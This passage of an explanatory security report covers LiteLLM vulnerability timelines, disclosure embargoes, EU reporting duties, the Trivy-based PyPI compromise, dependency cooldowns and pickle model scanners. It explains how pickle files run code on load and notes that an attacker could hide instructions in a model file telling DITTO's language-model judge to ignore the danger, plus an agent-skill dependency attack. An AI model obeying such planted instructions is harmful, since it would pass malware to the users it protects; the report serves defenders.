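The later steps all have dates. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* dates the fix, and LiteLLM published its own advisory, *SQL injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026). Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, describes the first known attack, which the security company Sysdig recorded. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, keeps the official CVE record, *LiteLLM* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* gives the US government's deadline.

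| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | LiteLLM releases the fixed version, 1.83.7 | 0 |
| 20 April | LiteLLM publishes the advisory on its own GitHub page | 1 |
| 24 April | GitHub adds the advisory to its global database, which scanners read | 5 |
| 25 April | GitHub reserves the CVE number | 6 |
| 26 April | Sysdig sees the first attack | 7 |
| 8 May | The CVE record appears, and CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog | 19 |
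| 11 May | CISA's deadline for federal agencies | 22 |

Clark's headline figure is 36 hours from disclosure to attack. He counts from the entry in GitHub's global database because that is when most automated warnings go out. The attack came five days and seven hours after LiteLLM's own advisory. The shorter figure fairly reflects the time many defenders had, but attackers could have read that advisory from the start. Sysdig sees only the attacks that reach systems it monitors, so someone may have attacked other servers earlier.

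The attacker immediately targeted the parts of the database that hold access keys, keys for outside AI services, and server settings. Clark saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys, but he still advised operators to replace every key on a server that had run an affected version while open to the internet.

Attackers used at least two other LiteLLM flaws in 2026. In June CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw let any logged-in user run commands on the server. LiteLLM had fixed this flaw in version 1.83.7 too, so anyone who installed that version in April was already protected. LiteLLM's bounty wouldn't have paid for a report of the flaw because an attacker needed a valid key to use it, which suggests the bounty is too narrow.

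The other flaw, CVE-2026-59822, let an attacker with a made-up key reach the tools connected to the gateway. Users needed a further upgrade, to LiteLLM 1.84.0, to fix it. Its CVE record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), appeared on 8 July. The next day, CISA's analysts noted no exploitation. According to the security company Corgea, CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 2 September. A KEV date shows when CISA had evidence of attacks, which may have begun well before.

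A week later, Shriki (2026) reported in *Off Guard* that researchers at the security company Wiz had confirmed this flaw on hundreds of servers open to the internet. They had used Anthropic's Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for weaknesses. They also scanned about 3,000 public LiteLLM servers and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. A patch does little to protect those servers because attackers can get in without exploiting the flaw.

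### Gaps in the public databases

The first attack on CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM, came when its CVE number was a day old and the record was still unpublished. Operators whose alerts depended on the CVE record or the KEV catalog heard nothing until 12 days after the attack. GitHub's database listed the flaw much sooner. The Python community's advisory database was the slowest, with an entry that OSV dates to 29 June, more than two months after GitHub's. Operators are safer with a tool that reads several databases, and they can also subscribe to a project's own security notices. Maintainers can help by requesting a CVE number before they publish the advisory, which LiteLLM evidently didn't do.

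The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to add its own severity score and list of affected products to most CVE records. Since early 2024 it has struggled to keep up with new records. On 8 May its page for CVE-2026-42208 showed GitHub's score of 9.3 and a note that NVD's own assessment was not ready. The missing assessment did little harm here because GitHub had already scored the flaw. If nobody has scored a flaw, a tool that sorts alerts by severity may rank it too low or leave it out.

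The CVE programme depends on US government money. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the programme was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment for 11 months, until March 2026. The programme has kept working since then, as the LiteLLM records from May and July show. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, which gives users another place to look but relies heavily on CVE numbers.

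### LiteLLM's private registry

LiteLLM (2026) argues that publishing a fix now effectively discloses the flaw, because an attacker can give a language model the old and new code and ask which vulnerability the change removed. LiteLLM's founders and security director say attack traffic used to follow advisories, and they now assume it follows releases. They responded with a private package registry, a server from which selected customers can install a fix before anyone else sees it.

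In October 2026, LiteLLM tried giving enterprise customers a fix before releasing it publicly. The fix was for a critical flaw that affected only servers with an enterprise licence. It let an attacker without a login become an administrator and, on some servers, run code. LiteLLM finished the fix on 6 October and offered it to enterprise customers through a private registry. On 27 October it released the fix to everyone, in four release lines, together with the advisory.

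LiteLLM called the pilot a success because customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the details. It also acknowledged that the team built, tested and published every release twice, and that its release engineers did little except backports for three weeks. The team struggled to make sure every customer knew of the fix and had installed it, so the embargo lasted a week longer than planned. In the announcement, LiteLLM asks enterprise customers who received no notice to get in touch.

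The permanent registry has since opened to enterprise customers. LiteLLM uses it only for the most severe flaws and promises to release every security fix publicly eventually. On 27 October, LiteLLM had yet to publish the detailed process and was still considering how to include users of the free version. It also plans to send the most severe fixes from its work with Trail of Bits to the registry first. It would be awkward if paying customers got the most important results before everyone else, because Patch the Planet exists to help open-source software.

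The pilot was an easy case, because the people who had to wait for the fix didn't have the flaw. If a flaw affected everyone, free users would stay vulnerable throughout the embargo and have no way of knowing. Supporters of the registry can fairly reply that the embargo postpones the dangerous period after publication without making it longer for free users, and protects enterprise customers in the meantime. Free users are worse off only if an attacker learns of the flaw during the embargo.

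A fix shared under embargo could leak before its public release. If each organisation with early access independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five organisations and about 40% with fifty. A leak needn't be deliberate, since anyone who steals one customer's registry password can download the fixed version and compare it with the public one. LiteLLM's own systems were also at risk. On 21 October, during the embargo, an attacker took over its release pipeline and published a malicious version. Enterprise customers who used the private release escaped that attack, but holding back fixes also gives an intruder more to steal.

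An attacker could also find the flaw independently, as Stenberg assumes would happen with curl's flaws. AI helps attackers both to read a patch and to find flaws without one, so it strengthens both sides of the argument.

LiteLLM's claim about releases also needs better evidence. In April, the first known attack came a week after the fixed version and less than two days after the advisory reached GitHub's database. This timing fits the older pattern of attacks following advisories. Clark thought the attacker had either read LiteLLM's database layout or used a language model, so the case doesn't show that AI was involved. LiteLLM may have seen different traffic since then, but its announcement gives no figures, and the company has a commercial interest in offering early fixes.

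A embargo of a few days is easy to defend when it gives early access to organisations that must rebuild the software for others. A longer embargo is also easy to defend when the flaw affects only the people with early access. When the flaw affects everyone, giving paying customers weeks of early access is much harder to justify, unless free users can also get it on reasonable terms.

### The same flaw in other projects

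Fixing a flaw in one project doesn't fix it in projects that copied the code. In October 2024 Meta fixed CVE-2024-50050 in its Llama software. The software received messages over the network and opened them with pickle, so anyone who could reach the port could run code by sending a message. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* reports that Meta replaced pickle with a format based on JSON, which holds only data.

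Over the following year, Oligo Security found the same mistake in other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ, after the ZeroMQ messaging library they all used. Some developers had copied whole files line for line from another project. The Hacker News (2025) lists NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, Modular's Max Server, vLLM and SGLang among the affected servers.

Each project needed a different repair. DigiconAsia reported that NVIDIA had fixed TensorRT-LLM in version 0.18.2 and that Modular had fixed its server too. vLLM's older engine remained vulnerable, which an operator could easily have missed after seeing "vLLM" on a list of projects that had responded.

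Dependency scanners are poor at finding flaws in copied code. A scanner compares the names and versions of installed packages with a list of advisories. If SGLang had installed Meta's package, an advisory about that package would have produced a warning. Copied code has no package name, so the scanner has nothing to match. Maintainers who fix a flaw in copied code can help by telling the project they copied it from and searching public code for the same lines.

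Shared components can cause a similar problem without any copying. In April 2026 the security company OX Security published an advisory about Anthropic's development kit for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. One part of the kit starts any program named in the command it receives, so every application that lets users set that command needs its own check on who may do so. LiteLLM now lets only administrators set it, but that change doesn't protect other applications built on the kit.

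Distributors also have their own copies to track. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540 vllm* (2026) records a flaw that lets a remote attacker disrupt a vLLM server. When Red Hat opened the entry on 26 May, an exploit was already public and vLLM's maintainers had not yet accepted a proposed fix. The entry still had the status "new" when it was last changed on 22 June. Customers can't tell from an open entry whether the product is still vulnerable, because staff may fix a flaw and forget to update the tracker.

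Distributors can also save users work by recording which packages a flaw doesn't affect. Red Hat added a list to the record for CVE-2026-42208 that marks four of its packages, including two for its OpenShift AI platform, as unaffected. Customers who run those packages don't need to upgrade urgently.

### How long finders wait

The person who found a flaw may publish it whether or not the maintainers are ready. Many finders give maintainers 90 days before publishing, a period that Google's Project Zero made customary. llama.cpp's maintainers ask for at least that long. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to act, and if they don't, users eventually learn of the flaw anyway.

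OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. A security engineer reviews each automated finding before OpenAI reports it privately, usually by e-mail or GitHub's private form. OpenAI doesn't set a deadline, and it normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent.

The exceptions are broad. OpenAI may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the maintainers don't respond or don't act with enough care, or if it considers publication essential to protect itself or the public. It may also inform government agencies such as CISA. Maintainers can't tell in advance how much delay OpenAI will tolerate, since the policy leaves that judgement to the company.

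A fixed deadline is more predictable, but it suits projects that receive only a few reports a year. Most of the flaws Anthropic's programme had reported were still unfixed in November. If finders published every report after 90 days, attackers would learn of many unfixed flaws, but if they waited for every fix, users might never hear about some flaws. OpenAI's flexible approach is reasonable for a company that sends reports in bulk, though maintainers would benefit from a promised minimum time before publication, such as 90 days unless attacks have begun.

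Finders can also publish in stages, with a short warning first and the technical details once most users have upgraded. News of a flaw often comes out more than once. In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported Check Point's findings on CVE-2026-35029, which let users with few rights take over the gateway. LiteLLM had fixed the flaw in version 1.83.0, before the April release of 1.83.7. Users who had kept up with releases didn't need to act, but the report gave a second warning to those who had fallen behind, and to attackers.

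### Reporting duties in the European Union

Until recently, maintainers mostly set these time limits themselves. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, has added legal ones. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to report it to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act sets three time limits:

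- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

The same 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as an attack on the systems that build it. The final report on such an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

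CVE-2026-42208 predates these duties, but it shows how they would work. If the company behind LiteLLM had first learned of the attack when Sysdig published its findings on 27 April, the early warning would have been due on 28 April and the fuller notification on 30 April. The fix had been available since 19 April, so the final report would have been due by 3 May, five days before CISA's listing. The company might have argued that no duty arose, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission, and Sysdig had seen attempts but no confirmed theft.

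The Act covers products that companies supply in the EU in the course of business, including products they sold before it took effect. A manufacturer is whoever develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A company that sells an enterprise edition of a gateway in the EU would normally count as a manufacturer. People who contribute code to somebody else's project and hobbyists who publish software without trying to make money from it have no duties under the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a lab that publishes only weights, because it defines software as computer code.

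Foundations that support open-source projects get lighter treatment. The Act defines an open-source software steward as an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, seems to fit that description. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development. Under the Act's timetable, the article that imposes these duties does not take effect until 11 December 2027, along with most of the remaining rules.

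Manufacturers that break the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stewards are exempt from fines, and small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour limit.

The reporting duty conflicts somewhat with the purpose of an embargo, because a company may have to describe a flaw to the authorities before it has a fix. In 2023 security experts warned in an open letter that this would create a collection of unpatched flaws that spies and criminals would want to steal. The final text lets the authorities delay passing on a report when there are good security reasons, which reduces the number of people who know about the flaw but doesn't remove the risk.

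The duty to tell users also limits private registries. While a flaw is secret and nobody is exploiting it, the Act lets a company give its customers the fix first. Once the company learns of attacks, it must inform the affected users, and it would struggle to maintain an embargo for everyone else.

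## Scanning dependencies and deciding when to update

An advisory only helps people who know they are running the affected software. A project can have hundreds of transitive dependencies, so most teams need a program to check them. Dependency scanners do this well for published flaws. But a scanner is also third-party software running in the release pipeline, and in March 2026 attackers got into LiteLLM through one.

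### How a scanner works

A scanner lists the installed packages with their exact versions, looks each one up in one or more advisory databases, and reports any whose version falls in an affected range. On a server with LiteLLM 1.82.6, for example, it reports CVE-2026-42208 and gives 1.83.7 as the version to upgrade to.

Many of the entries in these databases are for malware. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) reports that malware made up 82% of the npm entries and 56% of the PyPI entries in OSV, a public database that combines advisories from many sources.

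This kind of scanner doesn't examine how a project uses a package, so it produces false alarms. Developers who use LiteLLM only as a library, to call models from their own programs, never run the gateway code that contains CVE-2026-42208, but they get the same warning. Some scanners try to work out which functions a program can reach, which is harder in Python than in many languages because the code a Python program loads may not be determined until it runs.

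### What scanners miss

A clean scan means only that the databases list no flaw in the installed versions. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that the median time from the release of the first vulnerable version of an npm package to the publication of an advisory was about 71 months, with little difference between severity levels. A scanner would therefore have reported no flaw in a typical vulnerable package for nearly six years.

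Malware can also go unreported for a long time. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. Some tools, such as GuardDog from the monitoring company Datadog, look for malware by examining a package's contents instead of looking up its name. Datadog acknowledges that such tools need a rule that matches the attacker's methods. *CHASE* also cites a survey in which package manager operators named false alarms as a major barrier to automatic scanning.

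Scanners miss some vulnerable code because it has no package name of its own, such as copied code, as with the ShadowMQ flaws, or compiled libraries inside a package. For example, the Python package llama-cpp-python includes a compiled copy of llama.cpp. NVD identifies the versions with the RPC flaw by llama.cpp's build numbers, but a scanner that lists Python packages records only llama-cpp-python and its separate version number. The scanner therefore misses the flaw unless someone has also written an advisory for the Python package.

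### Lockfiles and hashes

Most projects specify their dependencies loosely, for example as "LiteLLM 1.80 or later". The installer then picks the newest version that fits, so two installations a day apart can contain different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. A good lockfile also records a hash of each file, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a secure lockfile, because it records versions without hashes.

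The attack on LiteLLM showed how few packages limit their dependencies tightly. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. Most set a minimum version and no maximum, and only 209 pinned one exact safe version.

The loose version requirements in those packages help avoid conflicts, because two libraries that each require a different exact version of LiteLLM can't be installed together. An application developer can instead use a lockfile to fix every version in the finished program. A library's lockfile doesn't help people who install the library, because the installer ignores it and uses the looser range. The final user therefore needs a lockfile too.

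Hashes also protect against a malicious package that has the same name as a real dependency. In December 2022, test builds of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers hosted on their own server. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded malware under it. The installer pip checked both places and installed the attacker's package, which it would have rejected if it had been given the hash of the real one. People who installed the Linux test builds between 25 and 30 December got malware that collected files and keys from their machines. PyTorch's developers then renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI themselves.

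Reviewing code is of little use if its dependencies can change afterwards. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep involving a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can use. One script named a dependency without a version. At the time of review, the package was harmless or didn't exist. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, which the agent would install the next time it ran the script, even though no file in the skill had changed. Pinning the dependency would have prevented this with almost no effort.

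### Bills of materials and Scorecard

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of everything in a finished program. It often includes the hash and licence of each component. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, so an operator can look up which services use a particular set of weights.

Such a list is most useful when a company learns of a bad release. In March, people who had never heard of LiteLLM could have installed it as a dependency of other software. LiteLLM published a community member's scripts for searching an organisation's build logs for the malicious versions. A company with a complete SBOM for each of its products could have checked those products with one search. But SBOMs usually describe what a company ships, and the malware also ran in temporary test jobs, so searching the logs was still worthwhile.

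OpenSSF Scorecard rates a project's development practices rather than its code. It checks a public repository for signs such as code review, recent activity and pinned build tools, scores each check from 0 to 10, and combines the scores into a weighted average. The result can help a developer choose between two libraries, but it can't show whether a particular release is safe. LiteLLM's code on GitHub was not compromised during the March attack, so there was no reason for its score to change.

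### How attackers used a scanner to reach LiteLLM

Trivy is a popular open-source scanner made by Aqua Security. Aqua says attackers took an access token from Trivy's automated build system in late February 2026. Aqua disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. According to the public CVE record, reproduced by the security company Mondoo, Aqua didn't revoke the old credentials all at once. The attackers could therefore have used a surviving token to steal the replacements. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) suggests that the token stolen in February may never have been replaced.

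On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. Projects usually choose a version of such a step by its tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code and that anyone with write access can move. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code, according to Aqua (Snyk and BoostSecurity count 75 of 76). As a result, even projects that had deliberately stayed on an old version ran new code. Snyk found that the malicious code stole the pipeline's secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the job looked healthy.

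A project can avoid being affected by moved tags if it uses a commit hash instead, which identifies one exact state of the code. PyPI recommends this for every build step.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran a compromised Trivy during a security scan. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three causes:

- All jobs ran on the build service CircleCI in one shared environment, so the scan could reach secrets that only the publishing job needed.
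- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two container registries were long-lived secrets in environment variables, which programs in the job could read.
- The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a version.

Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented the theft. A pinned older version of Trivy would not have contained the malicious code. Running the scanner in a separate environment would have kept the publishing credentials out of its reach, as would issuing short-lived credentials only to the publishing job.

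The attack more likely reached LiteLLM through the malicious Trivy program, version 0.69.4, than through the altered GitHub step, which Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* identifies as the cause. Steps of that kind are built for GitHub's own service, and LiteLLM's founders say everything ran on CircleCI. Aqua's timeline suggests that its team noticed the attack about three hours after it began, so waiting even one day before installing new versions of Trivy would probably have protected LiteLLM.

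On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. According to FutureSearch, the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package with pip was enough to trigger it. Both versions collected cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets. A bug in 1.82.8 made the malware start copies of itself without end, which FutureSearch says made the attack visible.

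LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected. Dholakia and Jaffer explain that it installs exact versions of its dependencies from a fixed list and doesn't use the compromised PyPI packages. Users who built their own images during the attack and installed the latest LiteLLM could still have got the malware. The exposed secrets also included the credentials for publishing container images, so the attackers might have been able to upload a malicious official image. A fixed list of dependencies wouldn't have prevented that.

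### How long the malicious versions were available

Accounts differ on how long users could download the two versions. Dholakia and Jaffer say about 40 minutes. FutureSearch says 46 minutes, ending when PyPI blocked downloads at 11:25 UTC. Red Sky Alliance says about three hours, until roughly 13:38.

According to PyPI's incident report, PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first upload. A user first reported the package 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined it 1 hour and 12 minutes later. (The parts add up to a minute less than the total, presumably because of rounding.) The first upload was at 10:39, so the first report came at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. PyPI can't have quarantined the package at 11:25 if nobody had yet reported it. PyPI also controls the quarantine and holds the records, so its figure of about two and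 a half hours is the one to use.

Anyone who checked old build logs for only the first 40 minutes would have missed nearly three-quarters of the period. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 in the whole period. LiteLLM's instructions to users were safer to follow than its headline figure because they covered every installation up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

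### Comparing immediate updates with cooldowns

Malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 152 of the 1,440 minutes of 24 March, so a machine that installed the newest version once that day, at a random time, had about an 11% chance of getting malware. A pipeline that installed the newest version every hour was certain to get it. A one-day cooldown would have eliminated both risks, because PyPI blocked the malicious versions long before they were a day old.

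Most well-known attacks follow this pattern. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malware. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day cooldown would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day cooldown, because none of those 40 stayed online for more than two and a half days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

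The five releases that lasted more than a day belong to only two packages, so the evidence for preferring a three-day cooldown to a one-day cooldown is weak. These were also famous attacks, so people may have noticed them unusually fast. Santos-Grueiro's larger count covers 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages. An advisory appeared within a day for 76% of them and within a week for 83%. Advisories often come after the registry has removed the malware, so cooldowns probably protect against a larger share than these percentages.

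The risk of waiting to update depends on how soon attackers exploit the flaws it fixes. The table compares the protection from malware with two cases of a security fix. In the first, attacks begin 12 hours after the fix is released. In the second, LiteLLM's April fix for CVE-2026-42208, the first known attack came a week after the release. Both cases assume that the user also applies the cooldown to security fixes.

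| Cooldown | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 | npm malware with an advisory by then | Exposure if attacks start after 12 hours | LiteLLM's April fix installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | None | 19 April |
| One day | 36 | 76% | 12 hours | 20 April |
| Three days | 40 | 76–83% | 2.5 days | 22 April |
| Seven days | 40 | 83% | 6.5 days | 26 April, the day of the first known attack |

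A one-day wait gives most of the protection from malware and has little downside. Extending the wait from three days to seven adds no protection in the 41 reconstructed cases and at most seven percentage points in the larger count, but it adds four days of exposure to a flaw that attackers exploit quickly.

Popular projects that use a cooldown have nonetheless preferred seven days. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has offered a cooldown since July 2025. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot (9%) had adopted the cooldown by the end of April 2026. Among the settings that gave a general delay, 64% were for seven days. The developer William Woodruff had recommended the same period in November 2025. According to Andrew Nesbitt's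 *package managers need to cool down* (2026), Woodruff had looked at ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week.

Projects seem to have little trouble using cooldowns. No project in the study gave them up entirely. A few removed the setting for some package types, but most of these did so because Dependabot had stopped working, and they later restored the setting. Many projects may not have thought much about how long their cooldown should be, because 43 of the 75 that adopted one purely for security did so after a warning from an automated checker. One project misspelled the setting and got no delay.

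In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot version updates (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub's explanation of the change, cites 21 well-known attacks and argues that three days outlasts most of them without delaying updates unnecessarily. On the evidence so far, three days is a better default than seven.

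A cooldown in Dependabot delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes. It doesn't stop a developer or build job from installing the latest version directly, as many LiteLLM users did. PyPI therefore advises setting the delay in the installer itself, for every project on a machine. The Python installers pip and uv both support this. Users should also check how strictly their tool applies the delay. pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, has had a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but it will still install a newer release if no older one fits. Setting the cooldown explicitly makes it strict in current versions.

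pnpm has another optional check that could catch malware that outlasts a cooldown. It refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had, such as a manual upload to a package that normally comes from an automated pipeline. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction it flagged all five releases that a one-day cooldown would have let through. But it also stopped the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One release caused 14 of those failures, and it was a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Attackers could also have got around the check for 15 of the 17 malicious releases it flagged by adding evidence of their own.

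### The exception for security fixes

Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip the cooldown by default when an update fixes a known vulnerability. Users of pip and uv can turn off the delay for a single installation. This exception removes most of the downside of waiting, but it only works once the tool has data showing that a release contains a security fix.

For example, tools that relied on GitHub's global database could not identify LiteLLM's April release as a security fix until the database listed the flaw five days later. A user with a seven-day cooldown would have depended on the exception, which could have applied from 24 April, two days before the first known attack. A user with a three-day cooldown would have got the fix as an ordinary update on 22 April. A short cooldown therefore gives some protection when an advisory is late.

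Pinned versions carry the same risk for longer. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. The advice was sensible at the time, but 1.82.6 contained the flaw that LiteLLM fixed in April. Anyone who left that version pinned was safe from the March malware but vulnerable to the April attacks. Teams that pin versions therefore also need a scanner to detect when a pinned version has a known vulnerability.

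An attacker could try to abuse the exception by presenting malware as an urgent fix, a risk readers raised in the comments on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). GitHub's human review of vulnerability advisories makes this harder but may not stop it. Users can reduce the risk further by installing the oldest version that contains the fix. In late May, for example, someone who still needed the April fix could have installed 1.83.7, which had been public for a month, instead of a release from that morning.

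### What happens if everyone waits

Critics argue that a cooldown works only because other people don't use one. Cal Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* calls those who update at once "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". On this view, malware is discovered when it harms them, so if everyone waited a week, the malware would still be there afterwards. The blogger insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, went further and accepted only one of Woodruff's claims for cooldowns, that they are easy.

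Brockmeier reports Woodruff's reply that security companies find much of the malware. Customers pay them to examine new packages, and they don't need to wait for a victim. Woodruff also thinks it unrealistic to expect everyone to wait before updating.

The March attacks give some support to both sides. PyPI acted on LiteLLM after 13 reports from users, and a bug in the malware had made infected machines malfunction. Better-written malware might have stayed up longer. But the attackers also hit another Python package, telnyx, and a group of trusted reporters triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine. The quarantine took 3 hours and 42 minutes, which was slower than for LiteLLM but well within a one-day cooldown.

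Woodruff's argument is plausible, but the measurements can't confirm it yet. The 41 releases in Santos-Grueiro's study came out when few users had a cooldown, and even in April 2026 only 9% of the popular projects in the Dependabot study used one. If early victims detect most malicious releases, those releases should stay online longer now that Dependabot waits by default. Data from after July 2026 could show whether they do.

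Attackers can also adapt by writing malware that does nothing for the first week. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. A cooldown also would not have helped against the moved Trivy tags, because the affected projects were not updating to a new version.

Paterson proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would accept a new release but hold it for some time before offering it to the public. Scanners and volunteers could examine it while it was held, and the registry would notify the maintainers that it was coming. LiteLLM's maintainers would then have heard about version 1.82.7 before any user could install it by default. A queue would also protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and remove the unfairness that Paterson objects to.

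Urgent fixes are again the difficulty, because a registry would need a way to let them skip the queue, and an attacker with a maintainer's credentials might use that bypass too. Developers who maintain several connected packages would also have to wait for each one in turn, unless they could request a queued version by name. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better than cooldowns but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

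## Checking model files for hidden code

Dependency scanners rarely help with model files, because anyone can upload a harmful model under a new name that no advisory mentions. Model scanners instead look for code inside the file.

The amount of checking a file needs depends on its format, and pickle is the riskiest of the common ones.

### How loading a pickle file runs code

Python's pickle module contains a small interpreter that runs a pickle file's instructions, called opcodes, in order. Each opcode can add values to a stack or take them off. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows the opcodes for a harmless file that contains one saved sentence. Two of them give the format's version and the length of the data. The next puts the sentence on the stack, another keeps a reference to it, and STOP returns the value on top of the stack.

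A model is a more complicated object, and Python has to call functions to rebuild its layers and arrays. Pickle therefore also has opcodes for importing a function by name and calling it:

1. A GLOBAL opcode imports the function named in the file and puts it on the stack.
2. Other opcodes put the function's arguments on the stack.
3. REDUCE takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

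A legitimate pickle file might name a function that turns a block of bytes into an array of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands, with a command as its argument, and the interpreter will call it. A pickle file can't define new functions, but this hardly limits an attacker, because Python has a built-in function that runs any text as a program. The malicious code runs during loading, before the user has prompted the model, and the model may then work normally.

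### Lists of forbidden and allowed functions

A scanner can read the opcodes without running them. Hugging Face's scanner uses a standard Python tool to read them and lists every function the file would import. It then has to determine whether any of those functions is dangerous.

A scanner can keep a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run commands, and flag any file that imports one. This causes few false alarms, but an attacker only has to find a dangerous function that isn't on the list, and Python's libraries contain too many functions for anyone to list all the dangerous ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a malicious test file that the company uploaded to Hugging Face, where the scanners didn't detect it.

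The other method is to list the allowed functions and flag everything else. Trail of Bits did this for its scanner, Fickling. A function qualifies only if it can't run code, read or change parts of objects, import anything else, or start another round of unpickling. Trail of Bits drew up the list from 3,000 files in popular repositories and found that most models use the same few functions. Harmless models that use unusual functions can still be flagged. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that such lists can slow developers down and lead them to switch the protection off. JFrog, which sells a scanner, favours a well-maintained list of forbidden functions.

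Some functions don't belong on either list. One is getattr, which fetches a named part of an object. YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, uses it during normal loading, but an attacker can also use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three existing scanners and their own on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Their scanner, also called DITTO, tracks what a file does with each imported function and gives the relevant steps to a language model, which decides whether they look malicious. PickleScan is the scanner that Hugging Face uses.

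| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a forbidden list | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowed list | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Use of each function, judged by a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that the scanner couldn't process. The test was harder than everyday use, because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for most of the harmless files.

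Fickling's result contradicts Trail of Bits' own test, in which Fickling passed 99% of clean files and caught every malicious one. Qin and colleagues probably used Fickling's default list instead of its longer list for machine learning. They say the default list allows only a few basic Python functions.

DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the others, and its accuracy depends on the language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could also hide instructions in a file telling the language model to ignore the danger. DITTO resisted this attack in a preliminary test, but that is too little testing to rely on.

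### When the scanner and the loader disagree

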